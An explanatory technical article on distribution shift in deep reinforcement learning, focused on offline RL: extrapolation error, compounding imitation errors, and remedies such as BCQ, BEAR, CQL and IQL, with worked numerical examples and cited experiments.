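# Distribution shift as a source of vulnerability in deep reinforcement learning, with offline reinforcement learning as the main case

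## How an agent learns, and how deployment can differ from training

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network, called the agent, to make a sequence of decisions. The agent receives a numerical reward for the results of its actions, and training adjusts it to collect more reward. What it learns depends on the situations in its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between those situations and the ones the agent encounters in deployment, and it can make a strong agent perform poorly.

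Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They took agents that had mastered the Atari game Pong and changed only the opponent's paddle, so that it stood still while the ball travelled towards the agent. An agent trained with the DQN algorithm went from winning by 19 points to losing by 15, apparently because it had been following the opponent's paddle, which normally moves up and down with the ball, instead of the ball.

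### States, actions and values

At each step, the environment is in some state *s*. In Pong, this is the position and speed of the ball and the position of both paddles. The agent takes an action *a*, the environment moves to a new state *s′*, and the agent receives a reward *r*. Often the agent cannot access the full state and works from an observation of it, such as the pixels on the screen. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network.

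The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight by means of a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms go about this indirectly, through a value function Q(s, a), which is the agent's estimate of the return it will get if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from then on. The algorithm does not wait for the end of a run to correct this estimate. It corrects it after each step, using what is known as the Bellman update:

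Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

In words, the value of an action is the reward it brings at once, plus the discounted value of what the policy would do next. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and the agent values its next action at 50. The new target for Q(s, a) is then 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5, and training moves the network's estimate towards that number. (If the policy chooses among several actions at random, the last term is an average over them. In Q-learning, the family to which DQN belongs, the policy simply takes whichever action has the highest value.)

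The reward and the next state in this formula come from experience, but the last term is the network's own estimate for an action, π(s′), that may never have been taken in that state. If the network estimates the value at 80 when the true value is 50, the target becomes 80.2, and the error passes back to the previous state and then to the one before it.

### Online and offline learning

In online learning, the agent acts, observes the result and trains on the new data. This gives it some protection against its own mistakes. If it overrates an action, it will tend to try that action, receive less reward than it estimated, and lower its estimate.

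Offline learning removes this check. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it as learning from a fixed dataset of recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The person or program that produced the records is called the behaviour policy, and the learner may not know which it was. The new policy acts in the environment only after training ends. This is appealing in medicine, where hospitals hold many treatment histories but no clinician would let a half-trained policy experiment on patients.

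Ordinary Q-learning can be used offline with almost no change, by filling its memory with the recorded data and collecting no new interactions. However, as Levine and colleagues explain, methods that work well with fresh data often learn poorly without it. To do better than the doctors in the records, a policy has to depart from what they did, but the records do not show what would have happened if they had acted differently. Value estimates for states and actions outside the data may be badly wrong (this is extrapolation error), and a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose value is overestimated. The usual remedy is some form of pessimism, which keeps value estimates low or the policy close to the data where data are scarce.

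The new policy's performance therefore depends heavily on coverage, meaning how well the dataset represents the states and actions that the policy would visit. No remedy can find a rewarding course of action that is absent from the data. Levine and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming adequate coverage, and say they knew of no non-trivial condition on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal policy.

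### When the agent's own choices lead it away from the data

Deployment can differ from training in three ways: the policy's own choices may lead it away from the training data, the environment may change, or an attacker may choose a change that makes the agent fail. The first can cause problems even if the environment stays the same.

Deployment can also differ from training in imitation learning, where an agent copies an expert instead of learning from rewards. Suppose a network learns to steer from recordings of a good driver. The driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do at the edge of the road. If a small error takes the network there, its next choice is less reliable, and it drifts further out. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors compound and that the resulting loss can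 grow with the square of the task's length.

Let ε be the probability that the learner picks a wrong action in the states the expert visits, let H be the number of steps, and let each step cost at most 1. The learner's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most

εH²

The square arises because the learner can make its first error at any of H steps, with probability about ε at each, and that error can spoil all the remaining steps, of which there are at most H.

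If an agent errs on 1% of steps and never recovers, the chance that it is still on course after *t* steps is 0.99 to the power *t*. Summing the chance that it is off course at each step of a 100-step run gives an average of about 37 steps off course. If each error were corrected at once, the average would be 100 × 0.01 = 1 step. The bound for this case is 0.01 × 100² = 100 steps, the full length of the run. An agent can't be off course for longer than that, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of H and εH², where H is the length of the run and ε is the error rate. The quadratic growth is clearer in shorter runs. At the same error rate, the agent is off course for about 0.5 steps in a 10-step run and about 2 in a 20-step run, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of steps off course.

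This is a worst case, but Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the loss does grow quadratically in some problems. They also propose an algorithm, DAgger, to address this. The learner runs its own policy, the expert gives the action it would have taken in each state the learner reached, and the learner trains again on all the data gathered. After several rounds, the training data include states that the learner reaches through its own mistakes, such as the edge of the road.

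With DAgger the excess loss is roughly uεH, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is a small constant and the excess loss grows only in proportion to H. If recovery is impossible, *u* can be as large as H and the advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that, without further assumptions, no algorithm beats the quadratic rate in the worst case, even one that can query the expert during training.

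An agent may stay off course because its data never covered the way back, in which case distribution shift is the cause and better data would help. But if no agent could recover from that state, as when a car is stuck in a ditch, more training will not help. The theorem concerns imitation rather than learning from rewards, but Levine and colleagues include it in their account of offline reinforcement learning as a warning. If errors can compound this badly when every recorded state comes with the correct action, the problem should not be expected to be easier when the agent has to work out the correct action for itself.

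### When the environment changes, or an attacker changes it

Robots commonly learn in simulation and then work in the physical world, where friction, delays and sensor noise always differ at least slightly from those in the simulation. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) discuss this "reality gap" as a leading reason why agents do worse in use than in testing. Online learning doesn't prevent this, because all its corrections come from the training environment. The Pong agents had learned online over 200 million frames, and the opponent followed the ball in every one.

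In an adversarial attack, by contrast, someone chooses the change for the harm it does. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, use a self-driving car to illustrate several kinds of attack. An attacker can disturb the camera or laser readings, so that the policy acts on a false observation, or tamper with the actuators, so that the car does something other than what the policy chose. An attacker can also corrupt the rewards or other data during training. Where several agents share an environment, an attacker may control one of them and use its behaviour to create situations that the victim handles badly, without touching the victim's software or sensors.

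Calling an agent robust means little without a threat model, which specifies what the agent should be robust against. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In a presentation of the same scheme, Vassilev's examples of capabilities include control over the training set, the model or the source code, and the ability to query the system. The attacker's knowledge can range from only the system's visible behaviour to full access to its weights (the "white-box" setting), which lets the attacker calculate which change to the input will alter the output most.

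A threat model should also specify how large a change the attacker may make. For attacks on observations, the limit is usually a budget, such as the maximum amount by which any pixel may differ from its true value. According to Xu and colleagues, most research on these attacks assumes such a limit, though they also describe work in which the attacker instead controls the victim's opponent. Results from one setting do not apply to the other. An agent that withstands every small pixel change may still lose to an opponent that moves unusually, because the images of that opponent are accurate.

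### Whether the mismatch was the cause

Distribution shift and vulnerability to attack are distinct ideas, and a connection between them has to be shown in each case. Some researchers use "distribution shift" broadly enough to include attacks. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024), for example, counts adversarial images as one type of shift and the sudden replacement of a teammate as another. This definition is reasonable, since an altered image does come from a different distribution than the training images. But it covers nearly any interference with an agent's inputs, so it doesn't explain why some interference ruins the agent and some leaves it unharmed.

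There is evidence that robustness to distribution shift and resistance to attack do not always go together. Schott and colleagues cite work on image recognition in which transformer networks coped better with distribution shift than older convolutional networks but were no more resistant to attack. Unfamiliar situations do not always harm an agent's performance. When Blüml and colleagues immobilised the flying enemies in the game StarGunner, the DQN agent's score rose from about 59,000 to 235,000. An attacker also may not need an unfamiliar situation if it can steer the agent into a familiar one that the agent has always handled badly.

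So for any reported failure, we can ask what differed between training and deployment, what wrong decision followed, and whether the mismatch was the only cause of that decision or one of several.

The last question is the hardest to answer. In a simulator, one can partly answer it by running the same trained agent twice with the same random seeds, once with the change and once without, as Fujimoto and colleagues recommend. The difference between the runs measures how the change affected the agent's returns, but it does not show that unfamiliarity was the reason. Showing that requires a further comparison. For example, one could train a second agent on data that include the changed situations and see whether the failure goes away, or try changes that are just as unfamiliar but were not chosen for being harmful.

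In Pong, the opponent stood still during deployment, and the agent wrongly positioned its paddle according to that opponent. This change triggered the collapse, since the rest of the game stayed the same. But when an agent trained with another algorithm, IMPALA, faced the same motionless opponent, its score fell only from 9 points to 6, with overlapping confidence intervals. The unfamiliar opponent was therefore not enough to cause a collapse by itself. Training was part of the cause, because an agent could win just as reliably there by following the opponent's paddle as by following the ball.

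## A simulated robot trained on another agent's data

An agent can fail even in the environment its data came from. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trained agents on recordings of a simulated robot and tested them on the same robot, with the same physics and rewards. These agents did much worse than the agent that had made the recordings. In one experiment, they did much worse even though they had learned from the same data as that agent.

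The robot, Hopper, is a single jointed leg that earns reward for moving forward without falling over. An action is a set of forces on its joints. Each force can take any value within a range, so an algorithm cannot compare every action the way DQN does with the few moves in an Atari game. DDPG, the algorithm in these experiments, instead uses a critic network to estimate Q(s, a) and an actor network, which is the policy, to propose an action. Training adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimates from the critic, even when those estimates are wrong.

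### The three datasets

In each experiment, one DDPG agent produced the data by acting in the environment. A second DDPG agent, with its own random starting weights, learned from those data without acting.

For the "final buffer" dataset, the acting agent trained for 1 million steps with heavy random noise in its actions (a setting of 0.5, where 0.1 is standard). The offline agent then learned from the complete record, which contains a wide variety of states and actions, so its coverage should have been good.

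For the "imitation" dataset, Fujimoto and colleagues trained 15 agents, kept the best five as experts and recorded 1 million steps of expert behaviour for each trial.

In the "concurrent" experiment, the two agents trained side by side for 1 million steps. Only one acted, with the standard amount of noise, and both learned from a shared dataset of every step it took.

The researchers tested the agents every 5,000 steps, without noise, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. To check the critic's estimates, they took 100 recorded state-action pairs, ran the current policy from each until the episode ended, and calculated the return it earned.

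The offline agent did significantly worse than the acting agent in all three experiments. With the final buffer, its value estimates were highly unstable despite the variety of the data. With the expert data, it soon began to prefer actions that the expert had not taken. Its value estimates then diverged, growing instead of settling, and it failed to learn the task at all.

The concurrent experiment is the most informative because it rules out poor data or an unsuitable algorithm or type of network as the cause. The acting agent learned well from the same data with the same algorithm and type of network. The two agents differed only in their starting weights and in which of them acted. Yet the offline agent performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the acting agent's stayed stable. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute this to the starting weights, which lead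 the two agents to favor different actions, while the data reflect only the acting agent's choices.

### How an unbiased error becomes an overestimate

Fujimoto and colleagues list three causes of extrapolation error:

- Absent data. If the dataset contains nothing similar to the action in that state, the network's estimate can be wrong by any amount.
- Model bias. Where an action's outcome is partly random, a few records may misrepresent the odds. If a risky jump fails one time in ten and the dataset contains a single successful attempt, the learner treats success as certain.
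- Training mismatch. Training reduces the average error over the dataset, so common actions count for more than rare ones. The estimates may then be poor for the actions that the new policy prefers, even if the data include some examples of them.

Giving more weight to the relevant records can reduce training mismatch, but it cannot help if there are no such records.

The upward bias comes from choosing the action with the highest estimate. None of these causes favours high estimates over low ones by itself. Suppose a state has ten unseen actions of equal true value, and the network's errors for them are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of the ten errors averages about 1.5, and with a hundred actions the largest averages about 2.5. DDPG's actor searches a continuous range of forces, which gives it many chances to find an overestimated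 one.

These overestimates accumulate as the Bellman update passes them back to earlier states. If choosing the action with the highest estimated value added an error of 1.5 at every step, and γ were 0.99, the value estimates would eventually be too high by 0.99 × 1.5 / (1 − 0.99), or about 149.

### A two-step example

Consider a task with two states. In the first state, the logged action earns nothing and leads to the second state. There, the logged action earns 1 and ends the run. Another action, which the behaviour policy never took, earns 0 and also ends the run, but the network estimates its value at 5. The Bellman update for the first state is then

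Q(first state, logged action) ← 0 + 0.99 × 5 = 4.95

The correct value is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. When the agent is allowed to act, it goes to the second state, takes the action it values at 5, and earns nothing.

The error can also make the agent choose wrongly in a state where the data are sufficient to identify the best action. Suppose the data also include another action in the first state, which ends the run immediately with a reward of 2. This is the best choice, but the agent estimates that moving to the second state is worth 4.95, so it moves there and again earns nothing.

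An online learner would start with the same wrong estimate, but it would try the worthless action and receive 0. If each attempt halved the error, its estimate would fall from 5 to 2.5, then 1.25, then 0.625. The action that earns 1 would then look better, and the estimated value of the first state would fall to 0.99. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimates can even be useful online, because they lead the agent to explore unfamiliar parts of the environment.

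An offline learner never receives that 0, because the worthless action is not in the dataset. Updates only correct estimates for states and actions in the dataset. The learner therefore never corrects its wrong estimate of 5 for that action, but still uses it in the target for the first state. Further training only brings the first state's estimate closer to 4.95, and more data from the same behaviour policy would not help, because that policy never takes the action. In a neural network, the problem can get worse during training because the same weights produce all the estimates. Raising the first state's estimate may also raise the wrong estimate of 5, which raises the target again.

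The agent's own value estimate does not reveal this. Training minimizes the difference between the two sides of the Bellman update, and at 4.95 that difference is zero. Anyone who compared agents by their own value estimates would prefer this agent to one with the correct estimate of 0.99.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, found this when they trained SAC, another actor-critic algorithm, on expert data from a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah. The resulting policy earned negative returns even though its value estimates were very large and positive. Larger datasets did not solve the problem.

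An engineer can sometimes catch such an error. If no run can earn more than 2, an estimate of 4.95 must be wrong, and estimates that grow without limit are easy to notice. But the Robohub post *data driven deep reinforcement learning* notes that value estimates may also stay finite and still fail to reach the correct values. The most direct check is to run the policy and count the rewards, which is often too risky.

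### BCQ: choosing among familiar actions

The remedy that Fujimoto and colleagues proposed is to restrict the policy to actions similar to those in the data. Their algorithm, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), chooses an action in three steps:

1. A generative model, which has learned to imitate the logged actions, proposes ten actions for the current state.
2. A perturbation network adjusts each proposal slightly, by no more than a set limit Φ, to increase its estimated value.
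3. A Q-network estimates the value of each adjusted action, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimate.

BCQ uses the same procedure to choose the action in the Bellman target, so it also keeps most unfamiliar actions out of the value estimates. In the two-step example, the generative model's training data for the second state would contain only the action that earns 1. The model would generate that action, and the first state would get a value of about 0.99.

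BCQ also trains two Q-networks and gives the lower estimate three quarters of the weight in the target. If the two estimates for an action are 1 and 5, the target uses 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. The estimates tend to differ more where data are scarce, so this weighting penalizes unfamiliar states.

The number of proposals and the adjustment limit Φ determine how far the policy can depart from the data. BCQ imitates the behaviour policy if it has one proposal and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning if proposals and adjustments are unlimited.

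Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on Hopper and two other simulated robots. BCQ was the only algorithm to match or outperform the behaviour policy on every task, and its value estimates stayed stable. Plain imitation did slightly better on the expert data, though, as one would expect when every logged action is good. A fourth dataset contained 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. On this dataset, BCQ far outperformed the noisy expert, while DDPG and plain imitation both did poorly.

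Further experiments help identify the cause of the original failure. When the researchers raised Φ on the expert data, which let the policy move further from the logged actions, performance dropped and the value estimates became less stable. They also trained ordinary DDPG on 5,000 steps of completely random behaviour on two much simpler tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm. It learned both, because random actions were enough to cover such small problems. Learning offline is therefore not always harmful, but it becomes so when the policy can choose actions that the data do not cover.

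Stable value estimates did not guarantee a good policy. The researchers also trained a policy to choose actions on which several Q-networks agreed, using groups of four and ten networks. This stabilised the estimates on the expert data, but the policy still strayed from the expert's actions and did worse than BCQ. However, slight changes to BCQ's settings sometimes made its value estimates unstable in the concurrent experiment on HalfCheetah.

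### What BCQ guarantees

Fujimoto and colleagues proved a guarantee for a simpler version of BCQ. It applies to problems with a finite number of states and actions in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. The algorithm stores its values in a table and considers only actions that appear in the data for the next state:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where (s′, a′) must be in the dataset

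The dataset must also be "coherent", meaning that whenever a logged step leads to a state, the dataset contains a step from that state, unless the run ends there. Recordings of complete runs meet this condition. The algorithm then converges to the best policy that uses only logged steps, given the usual conditions on the learning rate and on how often it revisits each record. This policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the dataset.

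The proof works because in a deterministic problem, one record is enough to know exactly what an action does. A policy that takes only logged steps therefore has no extrapolation error. It can still do better than every individual logged run by combining parts of different runs. If one run reached a junction quickly but ended badly, and another reached it slowly but ended well, the policy can follow the first run to the junction and the second from there.

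The guarantee no longer holds if outcomes are partly random, because a finite number of records may misrepresent their probabilities. It also does not cover the neural-network version, whose generative model may propose an action unlike any in the data.

### BEAR: a looser restriction

Kumar and colleagues gave a closely related account of the failure. Bootstrapping means correcting one estimate by means of another, as the Bellman update does. Bootstrapping error is the error that results when the second estimate is for an out-of-distribution action. They showed how it accumulates over successive rounds of updates:

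total error at (s, a) ≤ new error + γ × largest total error at the next state

If each round added an error of at most 0.1 everywhere and γ were 0.99, the total error could grow to 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. The new error for out-of-distribution actions may be far larger than 0.1, because training never reduces it directly.

Kumar and colleagues agreed that the policy should avoid such actions, but argued that BCQ restricts it too much by keeping it close to the behaviour policy's distribution, including how often it takes each action. If the behaviour policy acts almost at random, the new policy will too, even when a much better one could be learned from the data. They proposed a support constraint instead, which allows the policy to take, at any frequency, any action that the behaviour policy takes with more than some minimum probability. If the behaviour policy takes a good action 5% of the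 time, the new policy can take it every time.

The choice of this minimum involves a trade-off, which they expressed as a bound on how far the learned policy's value falls short of the optimum:

shortfall ≤ γCδ / (1 − γ)² + α / (1 − γ)

Here δ is the error added by each update, averaged over the data. C measures how far the permitted policies can stray from the states in the data, and α measures the loss from excluding better policies. Loosening the constraint raises C and lowers α. With γ = 0.99, the bound equals 9,900 × Cδ + 100 × α. This is far too loose to predict an actual return, but it shows why a very loose or very strict constraint is risky.

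Their algorithm, BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), applies the constraint approximately. It measures the statistical distance between a few of the policy's actions and a few logged ones, and keeps that distance below 0.05. With so few actions, the measure depends mainly on whether the policy's actions fall within the range of the logged ones, and less on how often each occurs. BEAR also uses several Q-networks and trains the policy on the lowest of their estimates.

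Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on simulated robots, using three kinds of data. "Ordinary learning" in the table is TD3, an improved version of DDPG that has no protection against unfamiliar actions.

| Source of the data | Ordinary learning | BCQ | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | Often does well | Does poorly | Exceeds the average return in the data |
| Partly trained policy | Far below BEAR | Far below BEAR, often close to plain imitation | Does best |
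| Near-optimal policy | Fails | Does well, close to plain imitation | Matches the near-optimal policy |

Ordinary learning did better on data from a random policy than on data from a near-optimal one. A random policy takes every action with equal probability, so no action is out of distribution. A near-optimal policy makes few mistakes, so its data contain little evidence of their consequences. This supports the view that coverage matters more to an unprotected learner than the quality of the recorded behaviour. BEAR's performance still sometimes declined over long training runs.

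### The Atari comparison

In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) then checked whether the failure also occurs in Atari games, where the agent chooses among a small number of moves. For each of nine games, they trained a DQN agent online for 10 million steps, stopped before it was fully trained, and used it to record another 10 million steps. The agent chose its moves at random a fifth of the time in 80% of the recorded episodes, and almost never in the rest.

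Offline DQN and two of its variants did poorly on these data. The best of the three was QR-DQN, which estimates a range of possible returns instead of only their average. It still generally did worse than the agent that had recorded the data, even though that agent made some of its moves at random. Drops in performance coincided with diverging value estimates, as they had with Hopper.

BCQ is simpler in this setting. The generative model estimates how likely the behaviour policy was to make each move, and BCQ discards any move whose probability is less than 0.3 times that of the most likely move. If three moves have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their ratios to the most likely move are 1, 0.5 and about 0.17, so BCQ discards the third and picks whichever of the other two has the higher estimated value.

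This version outperformed every other method on all nine games, but on most of them it only matched the recording agent playing without its random moves. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues concluded that BCQ was closer to robust imitation than to true reinforcement learning.

Earlier that year, Agarwal and colleagues had reported a seemingly contradictory result, that standard algorithms learned offline about as well as an online agent. Their dataset held 50 million steps from an agent's entire training history, so it included the behaviour of many different policies. The Atari comparison used 10 million steps, all from one policy. The broader coverage of Agarwal's dataset can plausibly explain the better results, although the studies were not designed to separate the effect of variety from that of size.

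### What later work kept

Later experiments confirmed the failure but changed the explanation for it. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) repeated the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari games. The passive agent again generally failed to learn properly from data that were sufficient for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different moves in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training.

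To find out how much of this was due to bootstrapping, they trained the passive agent on the same Bellman targets as the active agent, computed by the active agent's networks. The overestimation disappeared, but the passive agent still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. Bootstrapping therefore made the problem worse but was not its underlying cause.

In another experiment, they made an exact copy of an agent that already played well, froze the original and trained the copy on new data that the original generated. The copy's performance collapsed rapidly in all but the easiest games. The same thing happened when they trained the copy to predict the returns that the original had actually earned, with no bootstrapping and no maximum in the training target.

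A small example from Fujimoto and colleagues shows how this can happen. In state 0, action 1 earns a reward of 1 and leads to state 1. In state 1, action 0 earns nothing and leads back to state 0. The dataset contains only these two steps, which are the best possible behaviour. An older method that estimates values from similar records correctly values them at about 50.3 and 49.7 with γ = 0.99. But because each action appears only once in the data, the method gives it the same value in both states. The resulting policy always chooses action 1, and it fails because that action earns nothing in state 1.

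Ostrovski and colleagues concluded that the passive agent failed mainly because of a combination of gaps in the data and the way a neural network generalises across them. They have strong evidence that the data mattered. The passive agent did better when the active agent took more random actions, and did worse when it trained more on the same data. When 10% to 20% of its training data came from its own actions, the difference in performance between the agents shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. The network also mattered. When the passive agent shared all but the final layer of the active agent's network and trained only that layer itself, it performed just as well as the active agent. The mismatch between the data and the agent's own choices therefore contributed to the failure through the way the network generalised.

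BCQ and BEAR are early examples of this research, though later studies of attacks on observations have used BCQ agents as targets. Later methods keep the principle that an offline agent should not rely on high value estimates for actions its data do not cover, but are designed to be less restrictive. *Budgeting Counterfactual for Offline RL* (2023), for example, limits how many times a policy may depart from the data during a run, so that it can save those departures for the decisions that matter most. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) and similar methods lower the value estimates of unfamiliar actions instead of restricting which actions the agent may choose.

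## Conservative learning and what it protects against

Most modern offline algorithms include some pessimism, either in their value estimates, as in CQL, or as a penalty for moving away from the logged actions. This pessimism can affect an agent's behaviour in ways that have little to do with the reward.

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained pessimistic agents on false rewards, and many of the agents still behaved well. On one dataset, agents trained on the exact negative of the true reward controlled the Hopper robot better than agents trained on the true reward.

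### The penalty in conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced CQL in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It trains a Q-network with the usual Bellman update, but adds a penalty at every recorded state:

penalty = log Σ exp Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, logged action)

The sum covers all the actions available in that state, including those absent from the data. A coefficient α sets the weight of the penalty relative to the Bellman error. To reduce the penalty, training lowers the first term and raises the second. The largest estimate dominates the first term, as Levine and colleagues point out, so the penalty mainly lowers that estimate.

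Suppose a state has two actions, an unlogged one that the network values at 5 and a logged one that it values at 1. Since exp(5) is about 148.4 and exp(1) is about 2.7, the penalty's first term is log(151.1), or about 5.02. Subtracting the second term, the logged action's value of 1, gives a penalty of about 4.02. The first term pushes each action's estimate down in proportion to its share of the sum of exponentials, so the unlogged action receives 148.4 / 151.1, or about 98%, of the downward push, and the logged action receives about 2%. The second term raises only the logged action's estimate.

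If the estimates were reversed, with the logged action at 5 and the unlogged one at 1, the penalty would be only 0.02 and have almost no effect. So CQL's penalty matters mainly when an unlogged action has a higher estimate than the logged ones, which is when extrapolation error is harmful.

Kumar and colleagues proved that if α is large enough, the value CQL assigns to a policy, averaged over the actions the policy takes, does not exceed the policy's true value. Individual estimates can still be too high, particularly for common logged actions, because the second term raises them. A simpler penalty without the second term would keep every estimate below its true value, but would make the estimates lower than necessary.

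They also showed that the penalty has the same effect as charging the policy for departing from the behaviour policy. If the new policy always takes an action that the behaviour policy took with probability *p*, the charge in that state is proportional to

1/p − 1

CQL's penalty is 1 for an action that the behaviour policy took half the time and 19 for one it took 5% of the time. BEAR would allow the rarer action without a penalty, but CQL allows it only if the expected gain in reward outweighs the penalty.

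Kumar and colleagues tested CQL on D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. CQL had its largest advantage on datasets that mixed random and expert behaviour. On one such Hopper dataset, it scored 110.5, while the next best method scored 11.1. On purely expert data, CQL scored 109.9, BEAR 110.3 and plain imitation 109.0. On a much harder task, in which a simulated hand had to move an object to a new place, no method trained on human demonstrations scored above 1.

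### Two simpler methods

TD3+BC leaves the value estimates alone and changes only how the policy learns from them. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added one imitation term to TD3, the algorithm that had no protection in the BEAR experiments. The policy learns to minimise

−λQ(s, π(s)) + (π(s) − a)²

where *a* is the logged action. The first term favours actions with high estimates, and the second favours actions close to *a*. Suppose the logged action is a force of 0.2 and the estimated value rises by 1 for each extra unit of force. With λ = 0.4, the policy settles on a force of 0.4, and with λ = 0 it copies the logged action. *SelfBC* (2024) notes that TD3+BC also rescales the value term, so that the same setting can work on datasets whose values differ in size.

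Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine proposed in 2021, trains without estimating the value of any unlogged action. As *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, IQL learns a value V(s) for each state from the logged actions alone, using an "upper expectile", a kind of average that gives more weight to values above it than to values below it. If half the logged actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 1, the ordinary average is 0.5, but an expectile with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.9. IQL uses V(s′) in the Bellman target, so the target reflects the better logged actions. The policy then imitates the logged actions, each weighted by exp(β(Q − V)). With β = 3, the action worth 1 gets about 20 times the weight of the action worth 0.

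### What pessimism guarantees

CQL's lower bound is useful because it limits how badly errors in the value estimates can mislead the agent. Jin, Yang and Wang gave a general form of this argument in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2021). The learner subtracts from each value estimate a penalty at least as large as the possible error, then chooses the policy with the highest reduced estimate. That policy is nearly as good as any policy the dataset covers well.

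Suppose policy A truly earns 10 and the data are good enough to estimate its return to within 0.5. Its estimate is then at least 9.5, and at least 9 after the 0.5 penalty. Policy B earns 12, but the data on it are poor and the error could be as large as 4, so its estimate may be as low as 4 after a penalty of 4. The learner picks the policy with the highest reduced estimate, which is at least 9. Because reduced estimates never exceed true returns, the chosen policy also earns at least 9. The learner may miss B, but the policy it picks earns at most 1 less than A.

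In this theory, coverage is a ratio of visitation frequencies:

coverage ratio = how often the policy visits (s, a) / how often (s, a) appears in the data

The guarantee holds only if this ratio is finite everywhere the policy goes. For example, a driving policy might spend 10% of its steps braking for a certain bend. If 1% of the steps in a 100,000-step dataset show this, there are 1,000 examples and the ratio is 10. If 0.1% do, there are 100 examples and the ratio is 100. The penalty in Jin's algorithm shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so it would be about 3.2 times larger in the second case. If the dataset contains no examples, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee doesn't apply to that policy. The dataset only has to cover the states that a good policy would visit, not every state.

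The guarantee also assumes that the recorded rewards are the true ones and that the penalty is as large as the error, which is hard to ensure with a neural network. Most importantly, it assumes that the agent is deployed in the environment that produced the data. The penalty reflects how much data there is about an action, but it can't reflect whether the data still apply. If all 1,000 braking examples come from dry roads, the penalty for braking is small, and it stays small on an icy road even though the estimate is now wrong.

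Even in an unchanged environment, CQL protects against errors on unseen actions better than errors on unseen states. Kumar and colleagues note that training never evaluates the Q-network in a state outside the dataset, but the finished policy may enter one. Some methods use a learned simulator to generate new states and apply the penalty there too. The simulator's errors compound, so these methods usually simulate only a few steps from a recorded state. Modhe, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Unseen State Augmentations*, also started simulations from slightly altered versions of recorded states. They kept an altered state only if the predictions of several learned models differed moderately, since large differences suggested that the predictions were unreliable. This improved performance on several D4RL tasks, but it depends on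 the models being accurate near the data.

### Training on false rewards

Li and colleagues kept the environment the same but violated the assumption about rewards by replacing the recorded rewards in existing datasets with zero at every step, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They then trained five offline algorithms and measured the resulting policies by the true reward.

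The table shows average D4RL scores for ATAC, one of the most pessimistic of the five. ATAC searches the value estimates that roughly fit the data for those least favourable to the current policy, and trains the policy to do well even by those estimates. Walker2d is a two-legged robot.

| Robot and source of the data | Average in the data | Imitation | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negative reward |
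|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly trained policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker2d, partly trained policy | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, many policies from one training run | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, partly trained and expert policies | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

In the first row, all three false rewards led to better policies than the true one. These policies also did far better than imitation, so the agents were not just copying the data. The behaviour policy kept Hopper upright for an average of 457 steps out of a possible 1,000, while the ATAC agents with false rewards kept it upright for more than 995.

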